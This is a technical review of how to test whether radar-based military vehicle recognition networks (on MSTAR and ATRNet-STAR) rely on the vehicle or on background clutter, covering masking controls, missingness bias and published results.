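# Testing whether military image recognizers look at the target or its surroundings

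## What the tests have to establish

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the task of assigning a military target, usually a vehicle, to a class from a sensor image. Much of the published work uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from radar echoes collected along a flight path. The model, called a target recognizer, takes a chip, which is a small image cut out around one target, and outputs the name of a vehicle.

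MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is the standard public set of radar chips of military vehicles. Deep networks now score about 99% on it, but that score doesn't show whether they recognize the vehicle alone or rely substantially on the ground around it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a current image network on whole MSTAR chips and got 99.1%. The same kind of network, trained and tested on chips with the vehicle blanked out, still got 73.3%, where guessing gives 10%. This suggests that a network can often identify an MSTAR vehicle from the ground alone. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the code is public, the figures are means over three training runs, and another group had reported the effect as early as 2004.

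A background shortcut is a link between background and class that the model uses and that holds in the collected data but not in the field. If trucks keep to roads more than tanks do, a recognizer that gives weight to tarmac is using context, not a shortcut, and it will keep being right for as long as drivers keep the habit, though an opponent who knows about the habit can break it. If the background in a collection is informative but the model ignores it, only the collection is flawed. Introductions to the subject often include a story about an army network that learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks, but the story has no traced source and so isn't evidence.

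### What is in a chip

A radar chip has three regions. The target is in the middle and looks bright because its metal plates and corners reflect the pulse straight back to the radar. The shadow is the dark area on the far side of the target, where the beam does not reach. Everything else is background, which radar engineers call clutter. It includes grass, soil, bushes and sometimes a wall.

A network has less to learn from in a SAR image than in a photograph. A camera records colour and outlines that a person can follow, whereas SAR supplies its own illumination and records how strongly each patch of ground reflects it, producing a grainy field of brighter and darker points. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that such an image lacks colour and the target's complete geometric structure, which leaves the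 network to learn from the strength of the points and their arrangement, or texture. Grass also has both of these features. Its echo depends on the vegetation's height, density and water content, so two patches of one field can differ in ways that a network can measure but a person looking at the chip would never notice. This is a large part of why the problem needs tests and can't be settled by looking through the training images.

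Infrared chips record the heat a scene gives off, so they contain no radar shadow, and the contrast between vehicle and ground depends on the sun, the time of day and whether the engine has been running. A team that films one vehicle type in the morning and another in the afternoon unintentionally links ground temperature to class.

The shadow lies outside the vehicle but is not a shortcut, because its outline is a silhouette of the vehicle, stretched by a known amount. On flat ground, the shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle, which is the angle of the radar beam below the horizontal. A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow of about 9.3 metres at 15 degrees and 2.5 metres at 45 degrees. Shaya reports a 2018 result in which Heiligers and Huizing got 77.0% on MSTAR from the shadow alone.

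Something similar is true of certain echoes at the edge of the vehicle. Part of the pulse bounces off the ground onto the vehicle's side and then returns to the antenna. The ground and the side together act as a corner, and corners are very bright on radar. In another effect, called layover, the top of a tall vehicle appears shifted towards an elevated radar, over ground that the vehicle does not cover, because the top is nearer to the radar than the wheels are.

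One way to separate evidence about the vehicle from evidence about its surroundings is to ask what would move with the vehicle if it drove to another field. The shadow and corner echoes would, but the texture of the grass would not. The test is imperfect because a slope changes the shadow's length and wet soil strengthens the echoes, but the vehicle still causes the shadow and echoes, and both carry information about its shape. A tester who draws a mask tightly around the hull and treats everything outside it as background will therefore count legitimate evidence as a shortcut.

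Even a careful mask is only an estimate. Li and colleagues take their three regions from SARbake, an open set of outlines for MSTAR computed by projecting 3D models of the vehicles onto the ground. They warn that some of these outlines do not fully match the actual image.

### MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

Two collections supply most of the numbers in what follows.

Sandia National Laboratory collected MSTAR in the 1990s, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released it. The usual ten classes are two tanks (T62, T72), four armoured carriers and scout vehicles (BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60, BTR70), a self-propelled howitzer (2S1), an anti-aircraft gun (ZSU234), a truck (ZIL131) and a bulldozer (D7). In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of all studies of SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR. Under the standard protocol, called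 the standard operating condition, a model trains on chips taken at 17 degrees depression and is tested on chips taken at 15 degrees. Shaya's version of the protocol has 3,671 training chips and 3,203 test chips. The two-degree change is small, and both sets show the same vehicles in more or less the same field.

The chips are easy in other ways too. Milligan (2026) notes in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* that each chip holds exactly one vehicle, close to the centre, on fairly even ground. He argues that the set is good for building and debugging models but poor for judging whether they would work in the field.

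All the ground in MSTAR is flat grassland. Liu and colleagues note that the full collection covers three grass sites and that most of the public images come from one of them. People often describe the dataset as having one background per class, which is useful shorthand if it is taken to mean differences in clutter rather than terrain. Measurements suggest that a class's training and test chips share much the same clutter, and that the clutter differs somewhat from class to class. This link between class and clutter is well established. The most likely explanation, though still a guess, is that each vehicle stood on its own patch while the aircraft circled. Shaya says the collection details that might explain the link are not public.

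Li and colleagues measure one part of this by dividing the mean pixel value of the target region by that of the clutter and expressing the ratio in decibels (20 times its base-10 logarithm). At 11 decibels the target is on average about 3.5 times as bright as the clutter, and at 14 decibels about 5 times. The ratio differed between the ten classes but was nearly the same in training and testing within each class, so a network could use it to tell the classes apart.

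A stronger target on identical grass also raises the ratio, so a difference between classes does not prove that the ground differed. The standard tool that converts MSTAR to ordinary image files stretches each chip to a fixed range of grey values, so a very bright vehicle can make the grass around it come out darker. The grey level of the background may therefore depend partly on the target. Shaya avoided this problem by setting the contrast of each masked chip from its visible pixels only, and the background remained informative.

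A group at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. Its 40 vehicle types are civilian (cars, vans, buses, trucks and a few special vehicles), so they are only stand-ins for military targets. The dataset is valuable here because its backgrounds vary. A drone imaged the vehicles in five scenes (city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil), at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, in two radar bands and four polarizations. The vehicles sit off-centre in their chips, and each comes with a bounding box. Liu and colleagues give the size as 194,324 images, but that total counts most images twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Shaya counts 97,375 distinct chips in the ground-range version, and the table of splits in Liu and colleagues' paper adds up to the same figure.

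The dataset comes with several splits of these chips, and two matter here. The standard split, SOC-40, assigns chips at random, 70% to training and 30% to testing, so all five scenes appear in both sets. Two polarizations of the same vehicle, on the same spot and in the same pass, can end up one in training and one in testing, and a model that has memorized the spot will do well. The scene-change split, EOC-Scene, trains on sandstone and bare soil and tests on city, factory and woodland. It is uneven, with 19,584 training chips and 77,791 test chips, and only 11 of the 40 types appear in the bare-soil and woodland scenes.

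Any score from these sets needs to be reported with its chance level, the accuracy that guessing would give. Picking at random gives 10% with ten classes, 2.5% with forty, and 9.1% with the eleven woodland types. When classes are unequal in size, always guessing the largest one scores higher than picking at random. If one of ten classes supplies 18% of the test chips, a model that always names that class scores 18%, so a clutter-only score of 18% would not be evidence that the clutter contains information.

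### Three questions that are easy to run together

*Does the background carry class information?* This depends on the image chips, so it can be tested before the recognizer under suspicion is trained. The test is to remove the targets, train a new model on what is left, and see whether it beats chance. Beating chance is solid evidence that the background carries class information, provided that the mask removed the target and its traces. Failing to beat chance is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a different model might have found what this one missed.

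*Does this trained model use it?* The 73.3% above does not settle that, because the network that scored it never saw a vehicle and had no alternative to the grass. A network trained on whole chips has a choice, and different networks choose differently. Li and colleagues trained eight of them on the same MSTAR data and split each one's score for the correct class among target, shadow and clutter by means of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The clutter's share was 27% in a network called AM-CNN and 50% in ConvNeXt-Tiny. Their test accuracies were 97.2% and 98.2%. Nobody could have told from the accuracies that one leaned on the ground nearly twice as heavily as the other, and if anything the better score belonged to the worse habit. (The exact shares depend on what replaces a region when it is taken away, so the contrast between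 the two networks deserves more trust than either percentage.)

*Does the model fail when the background changes?* Users in the field care about this, but the standard MSTAR split cannot answer it. The background there hardly changes, so a model may rely on the ground and still pass. Failure at a new site is also weak evidence that a model relies on the background, because the target itself can look different. Liu and colleagues show buildings that put vehicles in shadow and trees whose echoes overlap them. Shaya's network scored 22.8% on the unseen scenes of ATRNet-STAR, and a version that saw only the vehicle still scored no more than 30.8%. The background did harm there, but most of the failure must have come from something else.

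Much confusion in this literature comes from using a test made for one of these questions to answer another. The most common mistake is to report a model's clutter-only score as if it were the fraction of the model's decisions that rest on clutter. The tests match the questions roughly as follows.

| Test | Question it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter-only control: train and test on chips without the target | Does the background carry class information? | Whether a model trained on whole chips uses it |
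| Target-only control: train and test on the target region alone | Is the target region enough for recognition without the background? | Whether a model trained on whole chips relies on the target |
| Test-time masking: hide a region from a finished model | Does this model use the background? | How much of the damage comes from the pixels that fill the hole |
| Background swap: put the same target on other ground | Does this model use the background, and does it fail on the grounds tried? | Whether the composite chips resemble real ones |
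| Held-out collection site: test at a place that supplied no training chips | Does the model fail when the background changes? | Which of the many changes at the new site caused the failure |
| Attribution map (saliency, Grad-CAM): assign each region a share of the answer | Does this model use the background? | Whether the map matches what the model actually computes |

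## Clutter-only and target-only control chips

People who build language datasets check whether a model can pass their test the wrong way by hiding the part of each example that ought to matter and scoring a model trained on the rest. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes this in four steps: choosing which part of the input to keep, cutting every training and test example down to that part, training a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and testing it on the reduced test set. The clutter-only control does this to radar chips by keeping the ground and hiding the vehicle, while the target-only control does the reverse.

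Removing part of an image takes more care than removing part of a sentence, because the hole has a position and a shape and can change the brightness of everything around it. If the hole is made carelessly, it can hide the vehicle but still reveal its size or outline to the network.

### Building the control

The steps below follow Shaya, whose runs on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR supply most of the current numbers.

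1. Choose a mask that covers the vehicle and, as far as possible, its shadow and edge echoes. A square is enough. In MSTAR it goes at the centre of the chip, in ATRNet-STAR at the centre of the bounding box.
2. Use the same size of square for every chip. A square fitted to each vehicle would be larger for a bus than for a car, and a network could sort the chips by the size of the hole.
3. Fill the hidden pixels in the same way in training and testing. Shaya sets them to zero.
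4. Normalize brightness on the visible pixels only. Shaya stretches each chip between the 1st and 99th percentiles of what remains visible.
5. Retrain. A new network learns from the masked chips, under the same recipe as the whole-chip network, and meets the test set once.
6. Repeat with several seeds (a seed fixes the random choices made in training) and give the spread. Shaya used three.
7. Compare the score with chance, and with a mask-position control. This is a network that receives only the map of which pixels are visible, with no image at all.

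This control retrains the network on chips with part of the image blanked out, instead of blanking out part of the input to a network that is already trained. A network trained only on intact chips might score poorly because the blank region is unfamiliar. Retraining lets the network adapt to the blank region, which makes this explanation for a poor score less likely.

### What the hole gives away

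Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much a mask's shape can reveal about an image's class. They used an attribution method to mark the pixels that mattered most to a classifier in each photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They then turned the marks into black-and-white masks and trained a new network on the masks alone. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with the most revealing masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Those masks were an extreme case because a classifier had influenced their shapes, but a mask drawn around a vehicle still shows its silhouette, which is good evidence of the vehicle's type.

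Their analysis shows where the leak enters. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked chip after filling, and let I(A; B) be the mutual information of A and B, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is all the class information that a network can get from the masked chips. The tester wants only I(C; x′ | M), the class information in the visible pixels once the mask is known. I(C; M) is the class information in the mask alone. The subtracted term is the class information that the mask would still add once the filled chip is known. With a zero fill, this term vanishes because a solid block of zeros is easy to find in a field of grainy grass. (A small network that Rong and colleagues trained to spot pixels with a fixed fill value made almost no mistakes.) The score then includes all the class information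 in the mask.

In MSTAR, masking every chip with the same central square prevents the mask from revealing the class, because M is then the same for all classes and I(C; M) is zero, whatever the fill. In ATRNet-STAR the vehicles sit off-centre, so the square moves from chip to chip, and its position might be linked to the type of vehicle. Shaya's mask-position control scored 5.2% there, where guessing gives 2.5%. The excess is probably real, because the training set held 800 chips of every type and the network could not gain by favouring the most common one, but it is small compared with the 63.3% scored from the visible ground.

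### The 2004 result

Shaya traces the evidence of a background shortcut in MSTAR to two early papers, Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005). The first, *ATR of Battlefield Targets by SAR*, written for a NATO symposium, compared results on MSTAR with results on a collection by the British defence company QinetiQ. According to Shaya, the two papers showed that several recognition methods scored high by exploiting identical clutter in MSTAR's training and test images, and warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions.

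Identical clutter should help a method that only looks up the most similar training chip more than one that has to learn a single rule for all the chips of a class. If the passes at 17 and 15 degrees covered the same patch from the same side, then a test chip has a training chip with the same bushes in the same places, and the lookup would find it. Learning a single rule from the clutter is harder, because there may be no simple rule that fits a patch of grass seen from every direction.

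### Why the score is a lower bound

Shaya hid the same 96-pixel square in every MSTAR chip and trained three different networks on what was left. They scored 61.8%, 73.3% and 79.2%. The pixels held the same information each time, so the two lower scores underestimated it, and the highest may have too. Any clutter-only score is therefore a lower bound on the class information in the clutter (or from a leak in the mask), because the model may have missed much of it.

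Feng and colleagues give a different reason why a low score is weak evidence. They built a language dataset in which each example has two sentences, and put one code word in each. The two words together determine the answer, but either word alone gives no information about it. A model that receives one sentence can't use the code words to do better than guessing, while a model that receives both can score 100% without understanding anything. A milder form of this effect occurs in real data. On a standard set of sentence pairs, a model that read only one sentence scored 70.1%. Adding a single noun from the other sentence raised the score to 74.6%, although the noun looked useless to a human reader.

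In radar chips, the ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness, which Li and colleagues measured in MSTAR, could be such a split cue. Neither network can compute it, because the clutter-only network lacks the target and the target-only network lacks most of the clutter. Normalizing on the visible pixels also removes the absolute brightness that could have substituted for the ratio. Both controls could therefore fail to reveal a problem in a dataset where this ratio alone identified the class. The normalization is still useful because without it the vehicle's brightness affects the pixel values of the grass, but it also erases any real difference in brightness between one patch of ground and another.

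In MSTAR, the link between class and the target-to-clutter ratio explains only part of the networks' reliance on clutter. Li and colleagues broke that link by rescaling the clutter at random, which left its texture intact. The clutter then contributed less to the networks' answers, but networks with many parameters still overfitted to it.

### Deep networks on the standard splits

The problem was already known by 2017, when Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017), in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, cited good scores with hidden targets as a sign of bias in MSTAR. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, pointed out that most deep-learning studies cropped the chips to their centres, which removed much but not all of the clutter. They proposed a way to cut the target out, and also trained a network on clutter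 alone. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, report that this network scored over 40%, a result they call counter-intuitive. This figure is compatible with Shaya's higher 73.3% because both are lower bounds on the same dataset.

The three networks in Shaya's runs differ in what they had learned beforehand. ConvNeXt-Small is a current image network that had already learned from ordinary photographs. SARATR-X is a radar foundation model, a large network that first learned general features from a broad collection of about 180,000 SAR images by filling in hidden parts of them. The third is a small convolutional network (CNN) with no earlier training. The last column of the table rescales the clutter-only score so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1.

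| Dataset and hidden square | Network | Whole chip | Clutter only | Chance | Clutter only, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 96 pixels | ConvNeXt-Small | 99.1% | 73.3% | 10% | 0.70 |
| MSTAR, 96 pixels | SARATR-X | 99.1% | 79.2% | 10% | 0.77 |
| MSTAR, 96 pixels | Small CNN | 80.6% | 61.8% | 10% | 0.58 |
| ATRNet-STAR, 80 pixels | ConvNeXt-Small | 90.8% | 63.3% | 2.5% | 0.62 |
| ATRNet-STAR, 80 pixels | SARATR-X | 91.3% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0.67 |

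The chips are 128 pixels wide, so the 96-pixel square leaves a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, or 44% of the chip. With a 64-pixel square, which leaves 75% of the chip, ConvNeXt got 74.9%. The extra ground added less than two points, and Shaya concludes that the class information is spread through the clutter rather than concentrated next to the vehicle.

A clutter-only chip can still contain traces of the vehicle after a square mask is applied. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) puts MSTAR's vehicles at roughly 40 by 40 pixels. For vehicles about seven metres long, each pixel covers a little under 0.2 metres, so the 9.3-metre shadow of a 2.5-metre-tall vehicle at 15 degrees is nearly 50 pixels long. The 64-pixel square reaches only 32 pixels from the centre of the chip, and the 96-pixel square reaches 48. The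 far end of a long shadow is therefore still visible around the smaller square, and the tip can show beyond the larger one. Very bright reflectors also leave faint streaks, called sidelobes, that can extend past a mask.

The exposed shadow probably contributes little to the 73.3%, because enlarging the mask from 64 to 96 pixels hides most of it and ConvNeXt lost only 1.6 points. The small CNN's clutter-only score was 75.6% with a 48-pixel square, 68.4% with 64, 64.0% with 80, 61.8% with 96 and 39.9% with 112. Part of the early drop may be due to the mask covering more of the shadow and vehicle edge. But the 112-pixel square leaves a border only 8 pixels wide, which few shadows reach, and this weak network still scored four times chance. A tester needs several mask sizes to check whether the score levels off once the mask covers everything that belongs to the vehicle.

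Some errors lower the ATRNet-STAR figure and others raise it. Shaya capped training at 800 chips per type, which lowers scores. The dataset's makers report 96.0% for a ConvNeXt trained on all the whole chips, compared with 90.8% here. The random split raises every score because it puts near-copies of many test chips in the training set. The file format may also leak information about the target. Shaya used 8-bit images, which have only 256 grey levels. If the conversion scaled each chip to its own brightest point, the grass beside a very bright vehicle got fewer of those levels, and later stretching can't restore them. A network could in principle infer the vehicle's brightness from the coarseness of the grass. Running the control on the original values would show whether this affects the result.

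### Two ways to compare with chance

Shaya describes 73.3% on MSTAR as about 7 times chance and 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR as 25 times chance. On that measure the newer dataset looks more than three times as bad. The rescaled score, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), puts them the other way round:

- MSTAR: (0.733 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.70
- ATRNet-STAR: (0.633 − 0.025) / 0.975 = 0.62

Both multiples of chance are calculated correctly, but the highest possible multiple depends on the number of classes. A perfect score is 10 times chance with ten classes and 40 times chance with forty. ATRNet-STAR's multiple is large mostly because it has more classes.

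Information theory explains why both rankings have some claim to be right. Fano's inequality gives the least information, in bits, that the clutter must carry for a model to reach a given accuracy. For k equally common classes and an error rate e, the bound is

log₂ k − h(e) − e log₂(k − 1), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

For MSTAR, with k = 10 and e = 0.267, this comes to about 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the class with certainty. MSTAR's classes are unequal in size, which lowers its figure slightly. For ATRNet-STAR, with k = 40 and e = 0.367, it is about 2.4 of 5.3 bits. ATRNet-STAR's clutter therefore demonstrably carries more bits, but MSTAR's provides a slightly larger share of the bits needed, 49% against 46%.

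The rescaled score is the better summary of how much of a benchmark someone could pass with no vehicle in the image. The multiple of chance mainly shows that the result isn't luck, which was never in doubt at these sizes. The difference between 0.70 and 0.62 shouldn't be given much weight, because the two datasets differed in mask size and kind of split.

### How much ground the target-only control keeps

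In the target-only control, where only the square around the vehicle was visible, ConvNeXt scored 98.5% on MSTAR and 87.3% on ATRNet-STAR, close to its whole-chip scores. Shaya concludes that the vehicle alone is enough for a high score on both datasets.

But the square is much larger than the vehicle. The median bounding box in ATRNet-STAR is 45 by 45 pixels, or 2,025 pixels, and the visible square is 80 by 80, or 6,400. About 68% of what the "target-only" network received therefore lay outside the box. Some of that is shadow, which is legitimate evidence, and the rest is ground. The box also has ground in its corners whenever the vehicle stands at an angle. Since the ground outside the square was enough for 63.3% accuracy, the ground inside it could also contribute a good deal. The 87.3% accuracy on target-only chips shows that the outer part of the chip is dispensable, but not that the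 vehicle alone is enough.

The MSTAR figure has the same weakness, since about 61% of its 64-pixel square lies outside a 40-pixel vehicle, but the small CNN's results offer a partial check. Its target-only score was 77.7% with an 80-pixel square, 78.5% with 64 and 78.9% with 48, where only about 31% of the square is outside the vehicle. Removing ground did not lower the score, so the ground within the square probably did not account for it. Shaya does not report scores for different square sizes on ATRNet-STAR. A direct test on that dataset would train a network on only the outer ring of the square, masking a fixed inner square big enough to cover the largest vehicle. If that network scored near chance, it would support reading the 87.3% as recognition of the target itself.

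A target-only control can be made by cutting along the vehicle's outline and removing the ground. The silhouette is fair evidence in this control, so the leak that Rong and colleagues describe does not seem to be a problem in itself, but the way the outline is made can still bring the label into the test. SARbake's outlines for MSTAR do this because they are projections of 3D models, and whoever draws one must know which vehicle it is to choose the model. Peng and colleagues add that a user in the field is unlikely to have such precise outlines before identifying the target. An outline computed from the image alone avoids this problem but will contain errors wherever the vehicle's edge is faint. Heiligers and Huizing report a score of 97.2% on segmented MSTAR targets, and the source of their masks should be checked before that score is attributed to the vehicle alone.

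Experiments also give conflicting results on whether extra background helps or hurts recognition. Dong and colleagues kept the central 40, 64, 88 or 128 pixels of MSTAR chips, masked the rest, and found that the accuracy of two standard networks fell as more background was left visible. They infer that background features can't help recognition. Shaya found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 99.1% accuracy on whole chips and 98.5% on the square. Whether background helps a given network on the standard split may depend on how the network was trained. But the general claim can't be right for MSTAR, because background alone identifies the vehicle 73.3% of the time on that split, even if it would be useless elsewhere.

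### What neither control can show

On MSTAR, one ConvNeXt scored 98.5% from the inside of the 64-pixel square, and another scored 74.9% from the outside. The two scores add up to more than 100% because the regions carry overlapping information and each network learned to use what was in its own region. Scores like these therefore don't measure how much a network trained on whole chips relies on each region, since it could have relied on either.

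Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this gap directly on language data. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that read only the second sentence scored 70%, and one that read both scored 91%, so the better model might have been ignoring the first sentence most of the time. To check, they took examples that a model could answer from the second sentence alone, or from simple word patterns, and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed while the second sentence stayed the same. A model that relied on the second sentence would keep giving the old, now incorrect answer. Across 600 such examples from this task and a related one, the models that read everything got between 75% and 90% right on seven of the eight kinds of edit,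 and 42% on the other.

That result doesn't carry over to radar, because those models had learned from a great deal of general text before they saw the flawed dataset, and a network trained on a few thousand MSTAR chips has much less to draw on. The same reasoning still applies, though. A strong clutter-only score shows that a whole-chip network could be relying on the ground, but not that it is.

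With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X beat ConvNeXt by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 on ATRNet-STAR, with every seed, while the two were level on whole chips. This shows that SARATR-X gets more information from the background when it has nothing else, but it doesn't establish Shaya's conclusion that SARATR-X relies on the background more. Shaya suggests, without testing it, that SARATR-X learned to model terrain texture by filling in hidden parts of radar images. A network could have that skill and make little use of it when a vehicle is in view. The comparison also covers only one foundation model with one training recipe, on chips enlarged from 128 to 224 pixels. To find out which network relies more on the background, someone would have to take the two trained on whole chips and test them on chips with altered backgrounds.

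## Masking the target, shadow or background in a trained model

Test-time masking uses a recognizer already trained on whole chips. The tester hides part of each test chip, runs the recognizer on the rest, and compares its score with its score on intact chips. The recognizer is not retrained, so the result applies to that particular model, which clutter-only and target-only controls do not test.

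The drawback is that the model has never learned to ignore a masked area, so it processes the black pixels as part of the scene. Accuracy can therefore fall because the mask hid evidence the model needs or because the mask itself disturbs the model, and the score alone doesn't show which. Scores can be much lower than those of retrained networks. On MSTAR, Shaya's retrained networks scored 98.5% from the area around the vehicle and 73% to 75% from the ground. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, 2021), a finished network masked without retraining scored 34% and 23%, respectively. Shaya used square masks and Belloni's team used tight outlines, but this probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because Heiligers and Huizing got 97.2% from segmented targets.

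### All seven combinations of regions

Belloni and colleagues took AlexNet, an early image network, already trained on ordinary photographs. They gave it a new last layer with ten outputs and trained it on randomly shifted MSTAR chips. For each test chip, they used the SARbake outlines of target, shadow and clutter to set one or two of the three regions to zero (black), then ran the same network again. This gives seven versions of each chip, including the intact one. The table shows the percentage of chips the network identified correctly, with the vehicles ordered by their score when only the target was visible.

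| Vehicle | Whole chip | Target only | Shadow only | Clutter only | Target hidden | Shadow hidden | Clutter hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSU234 | 99 | 99 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 72 | 99 |
| D7 | 100 | 88 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 87 |
| ZIL131 | 97 | 36 | 48 | 97 | 97 | 74 | 34 |
| BTR60 | 97 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 44 | 23 |
| T62 | 99 | 26 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 18 |
| T72 | 97 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 17 |
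| BMP2 | 96 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 29 | 60 | 11 |
| BTR70 | 100 | 6 | 2 | 70 | 29 | 98 | 5 |
| 2S1 | 97 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 97 | 4 |
| BRDM2 | 99 | 3 | 3 | 37 | 88 | 13 | 9 |
| All | 98 | 34 | 16 | 23 | 27 | 65 | 33 |

Hiding the clutter lowered the score by 65 points and hiding the target lowered it by 71, so this network appears to rely on the ground nearly as much as on the vehicle. Some of that reliance may be legitimate because, as Belloni and colleagues point out, the echoes between ground and vehicle count as clutter here but carry information about the vehicle's structure. They also cite the known match between training and test clutter in MSTAR as a likely cause of the BTR70's high score.

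Accuracy varied too much between vehicles for an average to show how much the network relies on clutter for each one. The network recognized the ZSU234 anti-aircraft gun with 99% accuracy from the target alone. For the BTR70 carrier, accuracy was 70% from clutter alone and 6% from the target alone. The network needed both to recognize the 2S1 howitzer. Its accuracy was 97% with both visible, 3% with only the target and 8% with only the clutter.

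### The answer a network falls back on

The network correctly identified the ZIL131 truck in 97% of its chips, whether it was given the whole chip, the chip with the target hidden, or the clutter alone. The network could be recognizing this truck by the surrounding grass and ignoring the truck itself. It could also be outputting "ZIL131" for almost any chip that shows ground and no vehicle. ZIL131 chips with the truck removed would then count as correct even if the grass in them were no different from the grass in other vehicles' chips.

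Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. With the target hidden, accuracy on the nine other vehicles averaged 18%, so about 82% of their chips were mislabeled, and anywhere from none to all of those could have been labeled ZIL131. Belloni and colleagues mention that the network may answer ZIL131 when its prediction is uncertain, but they offer this to explain a different oddity, a map on which no part of the truck seemed to matter.

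The D7 bulldozer looks like a clearer case of the same artefact. It scored between 80% and 88% in all three versions with black surroundings, and between 0% and 15% in all three versions where the ground was visible and something else was black. It seems more likely that black surroundings tend to produce the answer "D7" than that the network uses the bulldozer's shadow, which is how Belloni and colleagues interpret the D7's 80% from the shadow alone. Consistent with this, the eight vehicles other than the D7 and the ZIL131 averaged 3% from the shadow alone, well below the 10% of random guessing, which suggests that the network was giving most chips one of a few labels.

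The ZSU234 results hold up well under the same check. It scored between 72% and 99% whenever the target was visible, and 4% in all three versions where it wasn't. The BTR70 results are harder to interpret. It scored 70% from clutter alone, but 29% when the real shadow was put back. The same change raised the BRDM2's score from 37% to 88%. Since a shadow is already dark, the two versions differ mainly in whether a dark patch holds faint noise or pure zeros. When such a small change moves a score by 40 or 50 points, neither version reliably measures how much the network uses the ground.

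Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied this effect on photographs. They blacked out small patches of pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection with a thousand classes, and gave the pictures to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. As more patches went black, the network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, an effect they call missingness bias. The black squares look a bit like a crossword, so the network was in effect classifying the mask. The shift happened even when they blacked out the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the predictions were mostly unrelated to what remained.

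A tester can look for it in three steps:

1. Run an entirely black chip through the model. It is always the same image, so it always gets the same name, and that name is the first suspect.
2. For each masked version, count which class every chip went to, including the wrong answers.
3. For each class, subtract the share of other vehicles that got its name from the share of its own chips that did. If 97% of ZIL131 chips and 75% of all other chips come out as ZIL131, only 22 points are evidence about the truck's surroundings.

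Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, compress the count in step 2 into one number. Let p be the share of intact chips to which the model gives the name c, and q the share of masked chips to which it gives that name. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions:

D = Σ q(c) log₂(q(c) / p(c)), summed over the classes c.

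It is zero if masking leaves the mix of answers unchanged. With ten equally common classes, a model that calls half of the masked chips ZIL131 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine gets 0.74 bits, and one that calls all of them ZIL131 gets 3.3 bits. A high value after hiding the target does not prove an artefact, since a model that relies on the ground may associate typical ground with one vehicle more than with the others. A simple extra check is to cut the same vehicle-shaped hole in the grass next to the vehicle. This removes very little evidence of any kind, so if the answers still shift, the hole itself is the cause.

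### What to put in the hole

The fill value replaces the hidden pixels. It is usually zero, which is particularly awkward for radar because the shadow in a radar chip is already nearly zero and carries information.

Blacking out the target leaves a large shadow on the ground with no object casting it. Blacking out the clutter also nearly erases the shadow, because its outline is visible only against lit ground. Consistent with this, adding the shadow to a chip that showed only the target moved the score from 34% to 33%. The 65 points that Belloni and colleagues' network lost without clutter therefore include any contribution from the shadow's shape. When the shadow is blacked out, the ground around it stays lit and its silhouette remains visible, filled with pure black, so the fall from 98% to 65% can't measure the value of the shadow's shape. Belloni and colleagues suspect that hiding the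 shadow did the least harm partly because it changed the picture least, and they suggest filling the masked areas with values that follow the distribution of the clutter.

Peng and colleagues ran nearly the right experiment for measuring how much the fill matters. They trained six networks on MSTAR, then kept the target and shadow of each test chip and replaced the clutter with zeros, random noise (log-normal, a common statistical model of radar clutter), or real ground from a large scene recorded by the same sensor. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

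| Network | Zeros | Noise | Real ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 55.5 | 27.7 | 47.6 |
| AM-CNN | 62.4 | 28.0 | 48.9 |
| MVGGNet | 78.2 | 53.4 | 69.7 |
| ResNet18 | 73.4 | 68.0 | 56.7 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 85.9 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 83.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 |

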